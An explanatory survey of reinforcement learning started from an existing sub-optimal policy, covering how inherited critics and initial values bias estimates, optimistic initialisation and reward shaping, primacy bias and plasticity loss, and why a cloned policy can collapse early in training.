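# Starting reinforcement learning from a sub-optimal policy: biased value estimates and the need for expert knowledge

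## What does it mean to start reinforcement learning from an existing policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In the textbook setup, the agent begins with no skill and acts at random. Engineers often already have something better, such as a program that imitates a human expert, a hand-written controller, a previously trained agent, or a large pretrained model. Each of these is a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in a given situation, and learning can start from it.

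Papers use different names for the policy that training starts from. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) calls it a guide-policy, *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) calls it a teacher, and *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) calls it a base policy. The term "starting policy" covers all three. The starting policy is nearly always flawed, since a perfect one would need no further training, and the learner can pick up its flaws along with its skill.

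### The vocabulary, with one robot arm

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a block from a table. Many times a second, a computer reads the state, which consists of the joint angles and the positions of the gripper and the block. It then sends the motors a command, called the action. This leads to a new state and a number called the reward. The simplest reward is 1 when the block leaves the table and 0 at every other moment. An episode is one attempt, from the arm's resting position to success or time-out.

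A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, a lift after 20 steps is worth about 0.36 at the start and a lift after 40 steps about 0.13, so a faster policy scores higher. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode.

The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy π picks every action from there on. The value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the arm first takes action a, even if π would have chosen differently, and then follows π. The optimal values V* and Q* are the same quantities when π is the best possible policy. For example, if the gripper is just above the block, and from there the current policy lifts it in three attempts out of ten while the best possible policy would lift it in nine, then V^π is 0.3 and V* is 0.9, ignoring discounting. Both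 numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and using V^π where the learner needs V* is one source of the value bias that comes with a weak starting policy.

An agent with exact Q* would need nothing else, because it could take the highest-valued action in every state. It has to estimate Q from experience, and the standard tool is the Bellman update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

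Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, a′ the next action, and α a small number that sets how far each update moves the old estimate. Suppose the arm closes its gripper, gets no reward yet, and the estimate for the next state and action is 0.8. With γ = 0.95, the target is 0.76. If the old estimate was 0.5 and α is 0.1, the new one is 0.526. The estimates approach Q^π if a′ is the action the current policy would take, and if a′ is instead the highest-valued action, they approach Q*, at least in small problems where the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

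The 0.8 in that calculation is an estimate and may be wrong. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every movement without waiting for the episode to end, but it also carries errors from later states back to earlier ones. Uchendu and colleagues use the word more loosely when they ask how to "bootstrap a value-based RL algorithm with a prior policy", meaning how to get a learner started with outside help. The two senses are independent. An agent can start from an expert's policy and estimate values without bootstrapping, by averaging the returns of whole episodes, and an agent that starts from random behaviour can bootstrap at every step.

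Many systems use two neural networks, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates their value. Training pushes the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Some methods have only a critic, such as DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm known for playing Atari games, which learns Q and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The simplest policy-gradient methods have no critic and adjust the actor directly from the returns it earned. The difference matters because a starting policy can be used directly as the actor but has no obvious place in a critic.

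The source of the training data is a separate choice. On-policy methods learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that another policy chose, so they store old experience in a replay buffer and reuse it many times. Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and makes no new attempts. Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, divide the use of recorded demonstrations into an offline stage, when the agent has only the recordings, and an online stage, when it can also act and learn from the results.

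### Why learning from nothing is slow

An agent with no prior skill has to find its first reward by chance. Uchendu and Xiao (2022), in *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, describe a simulated hand that must open a door and receives a reward only when the door is completely open. Until then, it gets no feedback on which movements are useful, so it moves at random. It is extremely unlikely to open the door this way because the task is long and needs precise control.

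In a task with 20 steps, two possible actions at each step, and a reward for only one exact sequence, a random agent finds the sequence about once in a million attempts. With 40 steps, it succeeds about once in a trillion. Koenig and Simmons formalised this in 1993 with a problem built like a combination lock, and Uchendu and colleagues restate it for ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one. If all value estimates start at zero, the number of samples needed for some tasks grows exponentially with the length of the task. More sophisticated exploration methods avoid this exponential growth by favouring actions whose value is still uncertain, but they need a measure of uncertainty, which is hard to get from a neural network that works from camera images.

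Starting from a policy that already gets near the reward shortens the search. Uchendu and colleagues prove that if the starting policy visits the right states, the number of samples their method needs grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the horizon, even with ε-greedy exploration.

The other reason to start from an existing policy is cost. Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2022 that replicating AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the game StarCraft, would cost several million dollars. OpenAI Five, a system that played the game Dota 2 at a human-like level, trained for ten months while its developers kept changing the code and the environment. Restarting from random behaviour after each change would have been impractical, so they continued training from the existing network.

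### What can be carried over

A new learner can inherit four things from earlier work: the weights of the policy's network, a critic, recorded data, and the policy itself as a controller that can still be run. A project may well have only one or two of them.

The simplest way to start from an existing policy is to copy its weights, so that the new policy behaves like the old one from its first episode. When the skill comes from an expert, engineers usually obtain these weights by behaviour cloning. They collect pairs of states and expert actions, then use supervised learning, without any reward, to train a network to give the recorded action a high probability in the recorded state. AlphaGo's policy network began as a clone of human play, and reinforcement learning then improved it. Mu and Su state that an agent that only imitates cannot outperform the demonstrator.

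A policy's weights don't include an estimate of value. An actor-critic learner that starts with only these weights has a skilled actor and an untrained critic, whose noisy estimates can ruin the actor in the early updates. The weights also tie the learner to the old network's architecture. The OpenAI Five developers got around this with "surgery", which converts a trained network into certain larger ones. A team that trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube instead cloned each old policy into the new network, which works for any architecture as long as the new learner is also a policy.

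A critic ranks actions, which the policy's weights alone do not. But its estimates of Q^π are specific to the policy π, so they go out of date as the policy changes. *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation* (2023) addresses this by combining an old value function with the current policy's own estimate and gradually phasing out the old one. It is now unclear how much a pretrained critic helps. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, Dong and colleagues gave two learners the same starting policy, one with a critic pretrained on offline data and one with a randomly initialised critic. Pretraining the critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it did harm. They attribute this to the pretrained critic having learned the values of the starting policy, when the learner needed those of the better policy it was becoming.

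Someone who has only a policy can sometimes reconstruct a critic from it. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) does this for cloned policies without using their training data. The method needs the probability that the policy gives each action and the entropy, or spread, of those probabilities. Diffusion and flow-matching policies, two kinds of generative model now common in robotics, do not provide these by default.

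Recorded data consist of transitions, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. An off-policy learner of any architecture can train on them. Failures are useful too, because a critic has to learn from bad outcomes as well as good ones. *Replay across Experiments* (2023) describes one of the simplest ways to use recorded data, which is to train each new agent on a mixture of data from its own experiment and all earlier ones. The recordings don't cover actions that nobody tried. If no one gripped the block from the side, for example, a critic's estimate for that grip is guesswork. A dataset also can't supply an action for a position that the arm reaches only after training has changed its behaviour.

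A policy that can still be run gives an action in whatever state the learner reaches. In a roll-in, it acts for the first part of each episode, for example bringing the gripper to the block, and then hands over to the learner. It can also keep acting throughout while a second network learns small corrections to its actions. *From Prior to Pro* (2026), reviewing recent work on cloned generative policies, separates methods that retrain the policy's own weights from methods that steer or correct a fixed policy. For a roll-in, Uchendu and Xiao allow almost any kind of policy, including a script, another trained agent or a live human, as long as it acts on observations of the environment and does better than random exploration.

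The running policy doesn't provide value estimates, though, and querying it takes computation at every step. Agarwal and colleagues also object to making the learner permanently dependent on its teacher. A project may go through many generations of agents, and if each one depended on its teacher, the tenth would need the previous nine. They therefore require the learner to "wean" itself off the teacher during training.

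A running policy can also serve as a reference that the learner pays for leaving. The usual price is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π₀ for the starting policy, the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big]$$

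where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose π₀ approaches the block from above nine times in ten and from the side once in ten. A learner that moves to an even split pays 0.51β in that state. One that reverses the proportions pays 1.76β, so the side approach has to be better by enough to cover the cost. An action to which π₀ gives zero probability costs infinitely much, and the learner can never take it.

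Cloning and the KL penalty both keep a learner close to existing behaviour, but cloning applies to states in the dataset and the penalty to states the learner visits. Their results can differ greatly. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) reports that when the original data are gone and the policy keeps cloning the actions in its new online data, it forgets the pretrained behaviour and its performance on the tasks collapses, whereas a frozen pretrained policy still supports further learning. "Kickstarting", which Agarwal and colleagues tested on Atari games, is closely related to the KL penalty. It uses the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, up to a term that the learner cannot affect, and its weight shrinks during training.

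### Three ways to be sub-optimal

The most obvious defect of a sub-optimal starting policy π₀ is its low return, meaning that V^π₀ is below V* when averaged over the states in which episodes begin. A policy with a low return can still be a good place to start. Uchendu and Xiao give the example of a robot arm whose starting policy can move to the block but cannot pick it up. If only a lift earns reward, this policy's return is zero. But it already handles the long part of the search, which is reaching the block, so the learner only has to find the grip.

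Narrow coverage is harder to notice because a policy with narrow coverage can still score very well. A robot arm that always lifts the block from above, along one path, may succeed every time but give the learner almost no experience of other grips. Dong and colleagues found that even flexible generative policies tend to produce a narrow range of actions in each state. A critic trained on such a policy drifts towards V, the value of the state, and carries little information about which action is better there. In one test, the starting policy succeeded almost every time, but its critic still did not match the one learned online.

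Uchendu and colleagues measure coverage with a constant C, an upper bound on the ratio between how often the best policy visits a state at a given time step and how often the starting policy does. If the best policy is in some position at that step in 10% of episodes and the starting policy in 1%, the ratio is 10. If the starting policy is never there, no finite C exists and their guarantee does not apply. C compares only states, so a starting policy that moves a robot arm through all the right positions meets the condition even if it takes the wrong action in each. Theorems about offline learning commonly require the data to contain the right actions as well. The difference makes sense because an online learner can try the missing actions itself.

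A starting policy can also be good at a slightly different task. Mu and Su give the example of making coffee and washing a cup, which share the skill of picking up a cup and putting it down. Similarly, an arm that has mastered wooden blocks and now has to lift a sponge without crushing it can reuse its approach to the object but needs a different grip. The critic transfers less well than the actor because it estimates expected rewards under the old task's rules. The recordings may still be usable if the arm and the objects behave as before and someone recomputes the rewards for the new goal.

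## How does a weak starting policy bias value estimates, and does the bias fade?

A critic learned from a weak starting policy can be wrong in four ways. First, its estimates may be exact for the starting policy, when the learner needs to know what the best policy would earn (wrong-target bias). Second, an estimate can still contain part of its initial value if it has had too few updates. Third, a neural network's estimates for actions the starting policy never takes are guesses. Fourth, whole groups of estimates can be on the wrong scale, far too high or far too low, even for actions that appear in the data. How long each error lasts depends mostly on what the learner does next.

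### Exact values of the wrong policy

A task with two decisions is enough to show wrong-target bias. In state S, the action "take" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "continue" gives 0 and leads to state M. In M, "stop" gives 0 and "go" gives 4, and both end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The starting policy chooses "take" 95% of the time in S and "go" only 10% of the time in M.

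Under this policy, M is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so "continue" is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than "take", which is worth 1. Under the best policy, M is worth 4 and "continue" is worth 3.6. More data from the starting policy won't change the 0.36, because it is the correct value for that policy. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, note that updates which take the next action from a fixed policy converge, under the usual conditions, to that policy's values.

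The standard fix is to improve the policy in every state, compute the values of the improved policy, and repeat. In the first round, the learner compares 4 with 0 in M and switches to "go". In S it compares 0.36 with 1 and keeps "take", so its return from S is still 1. In the second round, M is worth 4, which makes "continue" worth 3.6, so the learner switches to "continue" in S. A longer chain of bad decisions can take one round per decision.

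This calculation assumes that the learner can inspect M at any time, but a learner that gathers experience by following the starting policy reaches M in only 5% of episodes. It takes "go" in 0.5% of episodes, or once in 200 on average, so after 200 episodes there is a 37% chance that it has never seen the reward of 4. Suppose its estimates for M begin at 0, its step size is 0.1, and it updates towards the highest-valued next action. The first four "go" actions raise the estimate for "go" to 0.4, 0.76, 1.08 and 1.38. "Continue" cannot overtake "take" until 0.9 times this estimate exceeds 1, which happens at the fourth "go", after about 800 episodes. A learner that acts on its own improved policy does even worse, because after the first round it always chooses "take" and never reaches M again.

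In a simulator, a shortcut is to begin some episodes in states like M. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) let an agent restart from states it had visited before. This improved learning on all four of their simulated control tasks, most of all where exploration was hard. If one episode in ten began in M, the learner above would see "go" in 1.45% of episodes, about three times as often as before.

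There is also a middle ground between the starting policy's values and the optimal ones. A learner that pays a KL penalty of strength β for leaving the starting policy can get at most the following in M:

$$\beta \log\big(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{4/\beta}\big)$$

With a very large β, "continue" is worth 0.4, as it is under the starting policy, and its value approaches 4 as β shrinks towards zero. At β = 2, it is worth about 0.9, still less than "take". At β = 1, it is worth about 1.7, more than "take", but the penalty in S is still strong enough that the learner chooses "continue" only 9% of the time.

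Fox and colleagues move along this scale during learning, starting near the fixed policy's values and weakening the penalty as data accumulate. Using the wrong target early on makes sense because updating towards the highest estimate also introduces error. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and noise independently makes each estimate +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the learner's estimate of the state's value averages 0.5. Economists call this the winner's curse. It does the most harm when the true gap between two actions is about as large as the noise. Bootstrapping can then carry the inflated value to earlier states.

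This overestimate shrinks as samples accumulate, and it shrinks faster if the learner acts nearly greedily, because the learner then visits overestimated states more often and those visits correct the estimates. A fixed starting policy doesn't respond to the estimates, so data from it alone don't provide this correction. Fox and colleagues also prove that some penalty strength between the two extremes makes the update unbiased. The proof doesn't show how to find that strength, and in practice they weaken the penalty on a simple schedule that they tune with short trial runs. They warn that an incorrect prior policy can hinder learning.

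### What is left of the initial estimates

In a table of values, each update with step size α keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate, so after n updates the initial estimate still has weight (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, that is 12% after 20 updates and 0.5% after 50. With α = 0.01, it is still 82% after 20. An action that the learner never tries keeps its initial estimate. The weight depends on the number of updates to that one entry, which can be much smaller than the number of episodes. In the two-state task, the starting policy takes about 400 episodes to update "continue" 20 times and about 4,000 to update "go" 20 times.

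Starting with the old policy's values can also help. Suppose the learner begins with that policy's exact values, which are 1 for "take", 0.36 for "continue", 0 for "stop" and 4 for "go". The value for "go" is already right, so every "continue" has a target of 3.6, and three tries raise its estimate above 1. If the learner chooses "continue" in 5% of episodes, that takes about 60 episodes, compared with 800 or more from a blank table. But a learner that always takes the highest-valued action never tries "continue".

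A second way to pass on what a starting policy knows is through the reward. In potential-based reward shaping, an engineer picks a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state looks, and adds this to every reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this extra reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), never changes which policy is optimal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that it has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Suppose two learners have the same experiences. One receives the shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. Each update changes both learners' estimates by the same amount, because the shaping term enters the first learner's calculation through the reward and the second learner's through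 its estimates. Their estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any policy that depends only on the differences between actions' values, such as ε-greedy, behaves identically in both.

Using the starting policy's V as a shaping potential is another way of setting initial values, and their influence fades in the same way. In the two-state task, the starting policy's values are 0.97 for S and 0.4 for M. The shaped reward is 0.03 for "take" and −0.61 for "continue", so the immediate rewards favor "take". The shaped reward for "go" is 3.6, so after discounting, the route through M is still better by 2.6, as it is without shaping. The optimal policy is therefore unchanged, but the immediate rewards initially steer the learner away from it. With the optimal values as the potential, the shaped reward would be 0 for "continue" and −2.6 for "take",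 so the immediate rewards would favor the optimal action from the start.

The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero where an episode ends, because no later step can subtract it again. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that this includes episodes cut short by a time limit. If the potential changes during training, for example because it is updated from a learning critic, shaping still preserves the optimal policy but is no longer equivalent to changing the initial values.

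### Low starts and high starts

Exploration depends heavily on whether the initial values are too low or too high. In the two-state task, a purely greedy learner that starts with all values at zero will repeat "take" forever if it tries that action first, because the estimate for "take" rises to 0.1. If all values start at five instead, each action the learner tries returns less than its estimate, so the estimate falls and the learner switches to another action. Even if it breaks every tie the wrong way, it reaches "go" by the third episode without any random actions, and it chooses "take" at most five times in all.

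The same difference appears in the theory. A blank start can make the search for a goal exponentially long, but Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the task's representation or to the initial values makes the problem tractable in deterministic environments, where every action has a predictable result. Their longer treatment, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), identifies the change of representation as penalising the agent for every action. The true values are then negative, so a table of zeros is already optimistic. According to Wiewiora, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when the initial values are below the optimal ones, but it grows only polynomially when they are optimistic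 and the environment is deterministic.

In 2001, Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* that a greedy learner with sufficiently large initial values converges to a policy as close to optimal as desired. They also gave a variant that gradually raises the value of every action the learner is not taking, which converges to the optimal policy.

Initial values far above the truth take a long time to correct, according to *The many faces of optimism* (2008). *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021), which studies the sliding-tile game, warns that they may lengthen training significantly. In the two-state task, the learner chooses "take" up to 26 times when its table starts at 40, compared with five times when the table starts at 5.

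No policy earns more than the optimal one, so a starting policy's exact values are never above the optimal values and are usually below them. A learner that inherits these values therefore usually starts with estimates that are too low. The exponential result is a worst case for a learner with no prior knowledge, and a starting policy that already reaches the goal removes much of the search. The risk is in states where the starting policy does badly, because its values there are furthest below the optimal values.

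Adding a constant to every inherited estimate removes the pessimism and keeps the ranking. With 3 added, the estimates in the two-state table become 4 for "take", 3.36 for "continue", 3 for "stop" and 7 for "go". A greedy learner tries "take" three times, which lowers the estimate for "take" below 3.36, so in the fourth episode it continues to M and chooses "go".

Müller and Kudenko worked out how large such a constant should be when the knowledge is supplied through shaping. On the first update in a state, every estimate still equals the initial value Q₀, so the estimate rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. A useful potential therefore has to give good actions a shaped reward above that threshold and bad actions one below it. They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid where an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one, with the optimal values as the potential. Every correct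 move then has a shaped reward of 0 and every wrong move a negative one, which is about the best guidance a potential can provide.

When all initial values were 1 or −1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 steps. At 1, trying even the correct move lowers its estimate, so the agent has to work through all the alternatives. At −1, trying a slightly wrong move can raise its estimate above those of untried moves, so the agent repeats it. With initial values of 0, the agent learned quickly but went through a long unstable phase because untried moves tied with the correct ones. Starting the values 0.01 away from 0 removed the ties.

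To fix this, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant that cancels both Q₀ and the ordinary step reward, which is easier than changing the initial output of a neural network. The shift cannot apply where an episode ends, since the potential must be zero there, so it can make every ending look attractive or every ending look bad. They consider it less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters how the episode ends.

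In *Some Insights into Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Li (2020) trained an agent to fetch food through one of two tunnels in an 11-by-11 grid. The shorter route, through the right tunnel, gave a reward of 1, and the route through the left tunnel gave 0.8. To imitate a designer who knows only the longer route, Li also rewarded the agent for reaching the left tunnel without getting to the food, giving 0.6 in 80% of cases and −0.2 in the rest. After 50 million steps, the agent reached the food every time, using the left route. By 90 million steps, it had switched to the right one.

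So the effect of the bad advice faded after another 40 million steps or so. But the learner was unusual in having no value function. It kept a pool of whole policies, which it altered at random and tested again, and it added new ones made from scratch. Once such a pool contains both routes, their rewards of 0.8 and 1 can be compared directly. A critic that has never seen the right tunnel can't make that comparison. The result also depended on the random changes favouring the same action in similar positions. Without that preference, the agent had not reached full success when the runs ended at 100 million steps. With it, the agent succeeded after about 8 million steps when Li rewarded any distance travelled instead of using the tunnel guidance. Li thinks the tunnel guidance was slower because the agent so rarely earned the extra reward.

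### When a neural network holds the values

Updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but updating a network changes its estimates for many states and actions at once, and it cannot get all of them right. In the usual training objective, as Tavakoli and colleagues write it, each squared error is weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. For a critic trained on the starting policy of the two-state task, an error on "take" weighs 190 times as much as an equal error on "go". The network will therefore estimate "go", the action that matters, less accurately than "take".

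Training can change a network's value estimate for an action that never appears in the data. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) points out that nobody can predict whether that estimate will be too high or too low. When rewards are never negative, an initial output near zero is in effect pessimistic. The paper's method therefore assumes the estimate is too low and adds a bonus that depends on how often the agent has tried the action. For an untried action, the bonus must be at least as large as any possible return, which means at least 100 if the largest reward per step is 1 and γ is 0.99. The method uses the raised values both to choose actions and to compute the bootstrapped targets.

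*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends the link between rewards and initial values to neural networks. Adding a constant b to every reward shifts all optimal values by b/(1 − γ), but the network's initial estimates stay near zero. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.1 from each reward lowers the true values by 10, so the untrained network's estimates are 10 too high and the agent explores. Adding 0.1 makes the estimates 10 too low, so the agent keeps to actions it knows, which suits offline learning.

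Müller and Kudenko object that a constant shift can change the optimal policy if episodes end at different times, and this happens in the two-state task. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes "take" worth −2 and "continue" followed by "go" worth −2.1, because the longer route incurs the penalty twice.

When values are stored in a table, updating towards the highest next value is guaranteed to end at the optimal values, whatever the initial values were, but this guarantee is lost with a network. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, study Q-learning with linear function approximation, where the value is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their one-dimensional example shows that the equation the learner is trying to solve may have no solution when the training data comes from an "oblivious" policy, one that does not depend on the current estimates, such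 as a frozen starting policy. If the training policy instead favours actions with high current estimates and keeps a little extra exploration, the estimates stay bounded and a solution exists, though it may not be the only one.

### Networks that stop learning from new data

Even when an agent collects the right data, its network may fail to learn from them. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. They used soft actor-critic, a common off-policy method, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. One agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally, but it still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

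In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. When the researchers gave its collected data to a freshly initialised copy, the copy learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the fault lay in the old network, which could not use them.

Their remedy was to reinitialise some or all of the network's layers at intervals and keep the replay buffer. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised the typical score of soft actor-critic from 501 to 656. Emptying the buffer as well was highly detrimental, so the remedy depends on the stored data. An agent that starts with only a policy's weights has no such buffer, and a reset would erase the skill it began with.

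Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the 100,000-update treatment on an easier task and disagreed about the cause. With overfitting alone, a network should still be accurate on the data it has seen, but here the value estimates for those data grew enormously, so the error was one of scale. The agents could still learn afterwards, but they first needed many samples to bring the values down.

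They suspected the growth began with overestimates for actions missing from the data, which bootstrapping and the optimiser's momentum then amplified. To test this, they penalised the actor for straying from recorded actions, and the growth became much smaller. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, the usual protection against overestimation, was not enough. A one-line change worked better. It fixes the length of the critic's last feature vector, so that only the final layer sets the scale. After 100,000 updates on the early data, agents with this change began to learn immediately.

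Later work also finds both lost plasticity and exploding value estimates. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft actor-critic on three movement tasks with artificial sensor noise. They measured plasticity, a network's remaining ability to learn, as the share of the error it could remove on a small artificial fitting problem. Plasticity fell most in the earliest stage of training. Noise worsened the loss on the harder tasks but helped to preserve plasticity on the easiest. The most drastic failure came on the running quadruped with strong sensor noise, where the plain agent's value estimates exploded and training never recovered. Resets worked best under sensor noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that preventing this explosion matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples.

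All these agents started from random weights. The closest test of an inherited network comes from supervised learning. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on half of a dataset, continued training it on the full dataset, and compared it with a network trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the continued network classified fewer new images correctly, 51.7% against 56.2% under one optimiser and 74.4% against 78.0% under another. A few passes over the first half were enough to reduce accuracy on new images. Logistic regression, which has a single best solution, lost less than one percentage point.

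Some training settings closed the gap, but then the continued network took as long to train as a fresh one, and its final weights correlated little with its starting weights. Ash and Adams had more success with a partial reset, in which they shrank all the weights towards zero and added a little noise before continuing training.

The precise reason networks become rigid is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025), which proposes a remedy. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, suggest that the network keeps the internal features it learned first and only recombines them. One reason may be that weights tend to grow during training, so the same update changes them by a smaller fraction. With the common Adam optimiser, doubling the weights halves the effective learning rate. Raising that rate again during training helped the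 network replace old features, both in continued image classification and in reinforcement learning. The increase has to be temporary, because fine adjustments need a low rate.

Longer pretraining seems to make the problem worse. *FIRE* (2026) describes a small language model trained first on Wikipedia text and then on a wider mixture, with the second stage starting from earlier or later checkpoints of the first. Plasticity loss was more severe in the later checkpoints. However, a fully reset model never beat the original, because losing everything it had learned outweighed the benefit of restored plasticity.

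Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, compared reinforcement learning from a pretrained network with reinforcement learning from a random start. They pretrained the network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then continued training with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The share of images that the network got right at least once in several attempts shrank with the pretrained start but not with the random one. Training only on the rare digits raised this share at first, but growing errors on the common digits then lowered it again. The more unbalanced the pretraining, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

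Their learning algorithm, GRPO, has no critic, so none of this came from bad value estimates. The network's weights alone were enough to keep it near its starting point. Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed language models so little that a linear approximation around the original weights almost reproduced the result. The divergence between the approximation and the actual model was about 0.04 to 0.13 after reinforcement learning, compared with 13 to 18 after supervised training.

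## Why can a good starting policy get worse as soon as training begins?

Unlike the pretrained networks in those last experiments, which stayed too close to where they started, learners with a critic often lose a good starting policy early in training. Uchendu and colleagues showed this by training an actor-critic learner to medium performance and then replacing its critic with one that had random weights. When training continued, the actor's performance decayed.

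Some losses are temporary. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, distinguish "unlearning", an initial drop from which the learner may recover, from forgetting, which makes recovery nearly impossible. They think some drop may be unavoidable, because in a task with a sparse reward a small change in the action can turn success into failure.

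### A skilled actor with an untrained critic

Suppose the robot arm's starting policy lowers the gripper onto the centre of the block, and the grip holds if the gripper lands within 1 cm of the centre. Each actor update moves the landing point in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. A well-trained critic's estimate peaks at the centre, so the actor stays there. A random critic's estimate slopes in an arbitrary direction. If it rises to the left, every update moves the gripper left.

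A shallow slope does little to slow the actor's first steps, because the widely used Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If each update moves the gripper 0.1 mm, the actor leaves the 1 cm zone after 100 updates. At one update per action and ten actions per second, that takes ten seconds.

The critic also learns during those ten seconds, but more slowly, because bootstrapping takes many updates to carry the reward back from the end of the episode. Once the gripper starts to miss, every episode returns 0. The critic then correctly learns that the current policy gets no reward, and the new data contain no evidence that the centre was better.

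Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation in *XQCfD*. The cloned policy is not optimal for a random critic, so training replaces it with a policy that is. On simulated hand-manipulation tasks, the comparison learners needed 100,000 to a million interactions to return to the cloned policy's level, but those without demonstrations in their replay buffer consistently failed to recover.

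The obvious remedy is to train the critic before the actor changes. Uchendu and colleagues repeated their experiment with such a warm-up, in which the critic learned from 100,000 steps taken by the pretrained policy. They considered this a stronger baseline to compare their own method against. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a language model trained on multi-turn tasks collapsed immediately with a random critic and no warm-up, but not with a warm-up. Setting the critic's initial bias to 0.1, with no random variation, also prevented the collapse and let the policy start learning sooner.

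A randomly initialized critic is not always harmful. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), letting a new critic influence the actor even during a short warm-up generally improved later results.

### Steps that are too large for the policy

A policy can get worse even with a good critic, because a single update can be too large. *Simple Flow Gradient* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on tool_hang, a long simulated assembly task that requires precision. The starting policy succeeded about half the time, but when it was trained with a critic, its success rate fell to zero within the first evaluations. With recorded demonstrations in the training batches and an extra loss that pulled the actor towards the demonstrated actions, the success rate stayed at zero for a fifth to a third of the run, then recovered to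 between 50% and 60%. Without the extra loss, it stayed at zero for about half the run. With neither the extra loss nor the demonstrations, it never recovered.

To separate the effect of step size from that of critic quality, researchers froze a well-trained critic and used it to take one gradient step on the starting policy. A step 0.01% the size of the network's weights halved the success rate. Yet a successful training run ended hundreds of times farther from the starting weights than that step, so the weights can move far if they move gradually. Random changes to the weights had to be about a hundred times larger than the gradient step to alter the actions by the same amount, and even then they did less harm.

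Lowering the learning rate 150-fold did not prevent the collapse, which lasted for the first 150,000 to 250,000 steps, although the learner later reached 85%. A fixed learning rate does not reliably limit how much the policy changes, because the same rate changed the actions about eight times as much early in training as later. Tang and colleagues therefore limit the change in the actions themselves. After each episode, they compare the old and new policies on a fixed set of states from the demonstrations. If the typical change exceeds 0.01, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1, they shrink the whole update until the change is within that limit. The next episode starts from the new policy, so the limit applies to each update, not to the total change over training.

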